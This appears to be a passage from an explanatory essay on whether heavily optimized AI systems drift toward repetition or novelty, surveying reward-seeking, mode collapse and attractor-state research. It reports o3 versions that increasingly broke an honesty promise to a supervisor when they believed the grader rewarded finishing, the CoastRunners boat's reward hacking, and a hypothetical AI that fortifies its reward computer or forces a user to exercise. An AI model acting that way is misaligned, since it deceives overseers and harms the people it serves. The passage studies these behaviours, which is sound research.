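Curiosity could spread in the same way, starting from whatever a model had picked up from human writing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but training can dramatically change how common each behaviour is. The predictions were more accurate when they also included how much advantage a behaviour had under the reward. Anyone forecasting curiosity would therefore need to consider the tasks and graders that developers use,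 as well as what the model learned from people.

### Learning to want reward

There is more direct evidence about another possible goal, reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This dependence is hard to observe directly, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader usually acts like one that aims to do what its developers intend.

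The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task that each could finish only by breaking its promise to be honest with its supervisor.

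They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single training run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The versions also sided with the grader more as training went on in 14 coding tests with disagreements over trivial matters, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Their behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the disagreement was between two authorities other than the grader.

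Other models may not develop in the same way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 results are strong evidence that this kind of training can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always will.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. They hope it will help developers find and address the pressures that cause misaligned traits.

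One such pressure may be the variety of tasks in training. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can either learn a separate trick for each kind of task, which takes 1 unit of training per trick, or learn to work out what any grader rewards, which takes 20 units. Learning the tricks takes less training if there are ten kinds of task, but learning to work out what the grader rewards takes less if there are a hundred. The toy model assumes that thinking about reward improves performance on average, and that this habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as more specific skills do. If either assumption fails, more variety may not make reward-seeking more likely.

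### Does seeking reward end in repetition?

If reward-seeking became an AI's terminal value, its best plan might well be repetitive, but this depends on exactly what it wanted. A comment on *Physics of RL* gives the example of an AI whose reward is calculated from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

If the AI wants the reward number itself to be high, it could set the number as high as possible and fortify the computer that stores it. After that, it would only need to maintain and defend the computer. If it also valued the reward of every copy of itself, it would have a reason to fill space with copies that each register the maximum, which would be tiling in the full sense.

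If the AI wants whatever the formula measures, it might force the user to exercise forever and keep them young with drugs. This future is repetitive because the formula gives a day the same points no matter how many similar days came before it. A formula that rewarded discoveries would lead to a different future, but not necessarily a better one, as the encryption device shows.

An AI might instead want high marks from a grader. Suppose it can earn at most one point per task and can choose its own tasks. Repeating a one-second task can earn it 3,600 times as many points per hour as doing a task that takes an hour. If the AI wants as many points as possible, it will look for the quickest task that gets full marks and keep repeating it.

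A toy experiment hints at how arbitrary the repeated task could be. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Ziqian Zhong (2026) let a small language model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as its reward. Sixty runs with the same starting point and prompts produced 60 somewhat different characters. One professed bliss, another was a loyal party member, and another simply announced that its draft was complete and deserved full marks.

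All these scenarios in which an agent tiles or endlessly repeats a task assume that it wants as much reward as possible over a very long time. An agent that wants only a high score on its current task has no reason to collect more reward afterwards. Højmark and colleagues tested how models behave on individual tasks, so their results don't show that o3 had any longer-term ambition. They also point out that a model may seek reward only in some situations, or only as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing its real goal. If reward is only a means, the model's plans for the far future would depend on its real goal, which may or may not be repetitive.

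During training, an agent that did want endless reward would be hard to recognize by a lack of variety, because developers choose its tasks and its work would be as varied as those tasks. If the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is correct, giving it a wider range of tasks could even make it more likely to want something it could get by repeating one easy task forever once it was free to choose.

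## What trained AI systems do when optimized hard

No trained system has been able to repeat one pattern on a galactic scale, but researchers have looked for smaller signs that optimization leads to repetition. They have found models that give nearly everyone the same answer, agents that get stuck in loops, and conversations that keep ending the same way. None of this is the same as preferring repetition. A model may repeat an answer because it doesn't remember giving it before, and an agent may be stuck in a loop that scores badly by its own goal. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would know that it was repeating itself and would choose to continue even if it could stop.

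### A boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It turned in a large circle there, timing its movements to hit each target just as the target reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

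The lagoon works like the best loop in the earlier three-state example. Each lap earned as much as the one before, and no normal way of finishing the course earned as much as circling. According to DeepMind (2020), the points for hitting targets had made circling the optimal policy, so more exploration would not have stopped the agent from circling. With diminishing returns, the agent would eventually have had to leave the lagoon. For example, if a target lost half its value each time the boat hit it, all three together could never be worth more than six full-value hits.

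OpenAI suggested training such agents on human demonstrations, since nearly all human players would try to finish the race. The boat's behavior is good evidence that optimization can produce a loop nobody asked for. But this agent learned only from the score, so we can infer little from it about a system that has also learned from people.

### Why training narrows a model's answers

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards answers that earn high rewards. If nothing opposed this, the best policy would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, just as the paperclip maximizer puts every joule into the best pattern. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that maximizing reward alone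 unavoidably makes a model's output collapse in this way.

Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let *p₀(y)* be the original probability of answer *y*, *p(y)* its new probability and *R(y)* its reward. Training then tries to maximize the average, over the model's answers, of

R(y) − b × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where *b* is the strength of the penalty. (The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) Under the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the result. This requires the expression above to have the same value for every answer, and so

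p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/b) / Z,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the original model gives two answers equally often, and they earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the better answer ends up exp(0.1/*b*) times as likely as the other.

| Strength of the penalty, *b* | Odds in favour of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | About 22,000 to 1 |
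| 0.001 | About 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used strength for the KL penalty. With a penalty that weak, a model that almost never gives the second answer is optimal under its training objective.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. That is true, but it doesn't help much in practice. At odds of 22,000 to 1, someone who read a thousand answers would have less than a 5% chance of seeing the less likely one.

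The penalty also keeps the trained model close to the original, which doesn't guarantee varied answers. If two answers earn equal rewards, the formula keeps their original ratio whatever the value of *b*. A model that started out giving one correct solution 15 times as often as another should still do so after training. Correct answers to mathematics problems often earn equal rewards, because graders tend to give every correct answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0.

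When two answers differ in both reward and original probability, the trained model may produce a good mixture of them only within a narrow range of *b*. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the original model gives answer A about 6.7 times as often as answer B, but A earns a reward of 0.75 and B earns 1.0. The two become equally likely when *b* is about 0.13. At 0.15, A is still slightly more likely. At 0.10, B is about 1.8 times as likely as A, and at 0.01 it is more than 10 billion times as likely.

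GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2. Any correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a full reward. They repeated the training with a range of penalty strengths and different random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model had favoured.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the best policy would have kept the original mixture, but runs that ended with only 2s had reversed the model's initial preference. The training process itself probably causes some of the narrowing. It can reinforce an answer only when the model gives it, so whichever number comes up more often early on gets more reinforcement. This kind of collapse is partly luck and has little to do with which answers earn more reward.

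### Training for variety

Once the cause is clear, changing the reward can remove much of the narrowing. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. A designer chooses a threshold for a good answer. From the good answers, MARA takes the one that the original model gave most often, *z*, and changes the reward of every good answer *y* to

R(z) + b × (ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y)).

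If we put this into the formula for the best policy, *p₀(y)* cancels out, and every good answer ends up equally likely. Suppose the original model gave a 1 in 90% of cases and a 2 in 10%, and *b* is 0.01. MARA leaves the reward for a 1 at 1.0 and raises the reward for a 2 to about 1.022. That increase multiplies the odds of a 2 by nine, which makes the two numbers equally likely. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

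On creative questions the results were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model with several methods, including GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, and two versions of MARA. These are the results for the version of MARA that produced the most kinds of answer:

| | Kinds of answer | Variety of meaning | Score from a separate grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
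| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| MARA | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

GRPO hardly changed the number of kinds of answer, given a margin of error of about 0.25, so there was little collapse to repair by that measure. MARA raised both that number and the quality of the answers, but the answers varied as little in meaning as they did under GRPO. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the usual method (6,834 against 6,569) but didn't cover a wider range of chemical structures.

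*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, so that rare answers get more reward. Under ideal conditions, the model then gives answers in proportion to their original rewards, without needing a penalty to prevent collapse. It would give the two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 about 53% and 47% of the time.

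These methods weaken the claim that reinforcement learning must make a model's output uniform, but the models they produce don't necessarily seek novelty. A model that outputs 1s and 2s equally often could do so forever, since it would get no reward for a 3.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how similar finished models' answers are. The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations, to more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times. To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match.

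Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

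Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less striking than they look. Random pairs of answers in the original study had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they usually answered different requests, so low similarity is expected. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of pairs were above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8. So there is some real convergence, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in a similar style. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

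Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers still used a river, compared with 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Nobody knows how these figures compare with human ones. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may have learned a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting answers from people online, but they suspected AI had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline. Without comparing each model before and after reinforcement learning, researchers also can't separate the effect of optimization from that of learning from similar text.

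When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

These studies are a limited test of novelty-seeking because each answer comes from a separate conversation. A model that produces its fiftieth river has no record of the other 49. Someone with amnesia who heard the same question every morning might also give the same answer each time, however much they liked new ideas. A test of whether a model minds repetition has to let it see that it is repeating itself.

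### Losing a balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models on simple, long tasks in which the model could see what it had done before. Each task had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model read a short description of its situation, chose an action and saw the resulting reward.

Both models mostly kept a single randomly fluctuating quantity near its target. When managing two quantities, they often did well for a while and then pushed one far beyond its target. One model began to consume more at each step than at the step before. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other quantity, although it could have managed both without any trade-off.

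In another task, the models could harvest from two sources, with diminishing returns from each source and a limit on the total harvest per step. The best plan was therefore to take some from each, but both models frequently took their whole harvest from one. They did much better with an explicit hint about balance, though some runs still went wrong after a good start.

These failures only partly resemble the runaway optimization people fear from a paperclip maximizer, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the two. The boat in the lagoon got more reward by repeating itself, but these models got less. An agent that maximized its reward would have kept the balance, so the failures may have come from too little optimization.

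*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta's account of the same experiments, suggests as one explanation that the models came to imitate their own recent actions instead of following their instructions. That would fit language models' tendency to get into loops, which is one reason to expect working agents to have some form of boredom. It could also explain the growing consumption, if a model continued the upward trend in its last few numbers. Hiding the earlier actions while still showing the current state would help to test this, because the pattern would persist only if the model was pursuing more of the quantity rather than copying itself. The 2025 version of *BioBlue* gives no failure rates, and larger models might do better.

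Language models also seem to stop exploring too early. *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, a 2026 study, asked three of them to find the best point of an unknown function by proposing one point at a time. Each new proposal was close to the best point so far, even when the prompt told the model to search in a more careful statistical way. This worked on functions with many good points, but on physical tasks where the best point was isolated, all three models did worse than CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm that spreads its guesses more widely. Here too, repetition was a weakness. A better optimizer would explore for longer, though it might still repeat whatever it found.

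### Models that talk to each other

The AI company Anthropic found another kind of repetition in 2025, when it let two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk freely. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or near-empty messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

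Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, which gave it specific tasks or roles.

Nobody knows whether the model feels anything, and neither copy was earning a reward for what it wrote, so we can't assume that this is a small-scale version of hedonium, with two minds giving up everything else for bliss. A common explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If each turn made the tone 10% more intense, it would be about twice as intense after seven turns and 17 times as intense after 30. Two people who kept trying to be more polite than each other could also end up in an equally odd exchange that neither wanted.

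Anthropic also ran conversations that either copy could end at any time. These typically lasted about seven turns and ended naturally before any spiritual content or silence. The model could have carried on, so this suggests it had no strong desire to reach the blissful state. Yet when Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts of the longer conversations, it described them as positive and concluded that such interactions should continue.

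Later models discuss other topics when they talk to themselves. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic for several models, based on 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The figure for Mythos Preview is from *Section 7* of the same summary.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
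| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

Fifty-five percent of conversations between two copies of Mythos Preview ended in a coherent loop about being unable to conclude. The copies apparently recognized their situation and could describe it but kept looping, so recognizing a loop is not enough to break it, at least for a model that has to keep replying.

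In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models from several companies debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When both debaters were copies of one model, the debates drifted towards a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The same thing happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and when some of the debates were repeated with new random seeds. In mixed pairs, some models changed much more than others. Claude Haiku tended to draw its partners into commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

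One of their measures is less convincing. To show that each model has a region of its own, they divide the average squared distance between its final answers and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own answers. This ratio can never be below 1, because the average distance between two groups includes the spread within each, so the fact that all eight models score above 1 is not the sign of separation they take it to be. Two models with equally wide regions that overlapped completely would both score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The plots of how conversations move apart and the repeated runs are better evidence.

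Even if the regions are real, they are broad enough that two debates ending in the same one can differ in topic and wording. This is closer to a person's habits of speech than to an exact repetition. The results also complicate the finding in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give similar short answers, because here the models start close together and move apart as the conversation goes on.

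### Models faced with repetition

A few informal experiments come closer to testing for boredom, because the model can see the repetition and is free to respond to it. The user sends only the word "hi", over and over. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sounded irritated, warned that it would stop replying if this continued, and then stopped. Claude 3 Opus treated the greetings as a meditative ritual, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

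Anthropic later studied Claude Mythos Preview's reactions on a larger scale. According to the summary's *Overview*, the model turned the greetings into long serialized stories with recurring characters and ceremonies to mark milestones, and the stories differed between conversations. This is the clearest evidence here against the idea that training makes models indifferent to repetition. The model received the same input at every turn and could most easily have sent the same greeting back, but it kept inventing things.

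The stories don't show that the model values novelty for its own sake. People who write fiction rarely repeat a line forty times, so a model that learned from their writing might well continue with a story. Its training may also have rewarded lively replies. The earlier test asked whether a paperclip maximizer would give up even one clip to do something new, and these models gave up nothing by telling stories. A stricter test would reward the model slightly more for returning the same greeting each time, tell it that nobody would read the replies, and see whether it still wrote stories.
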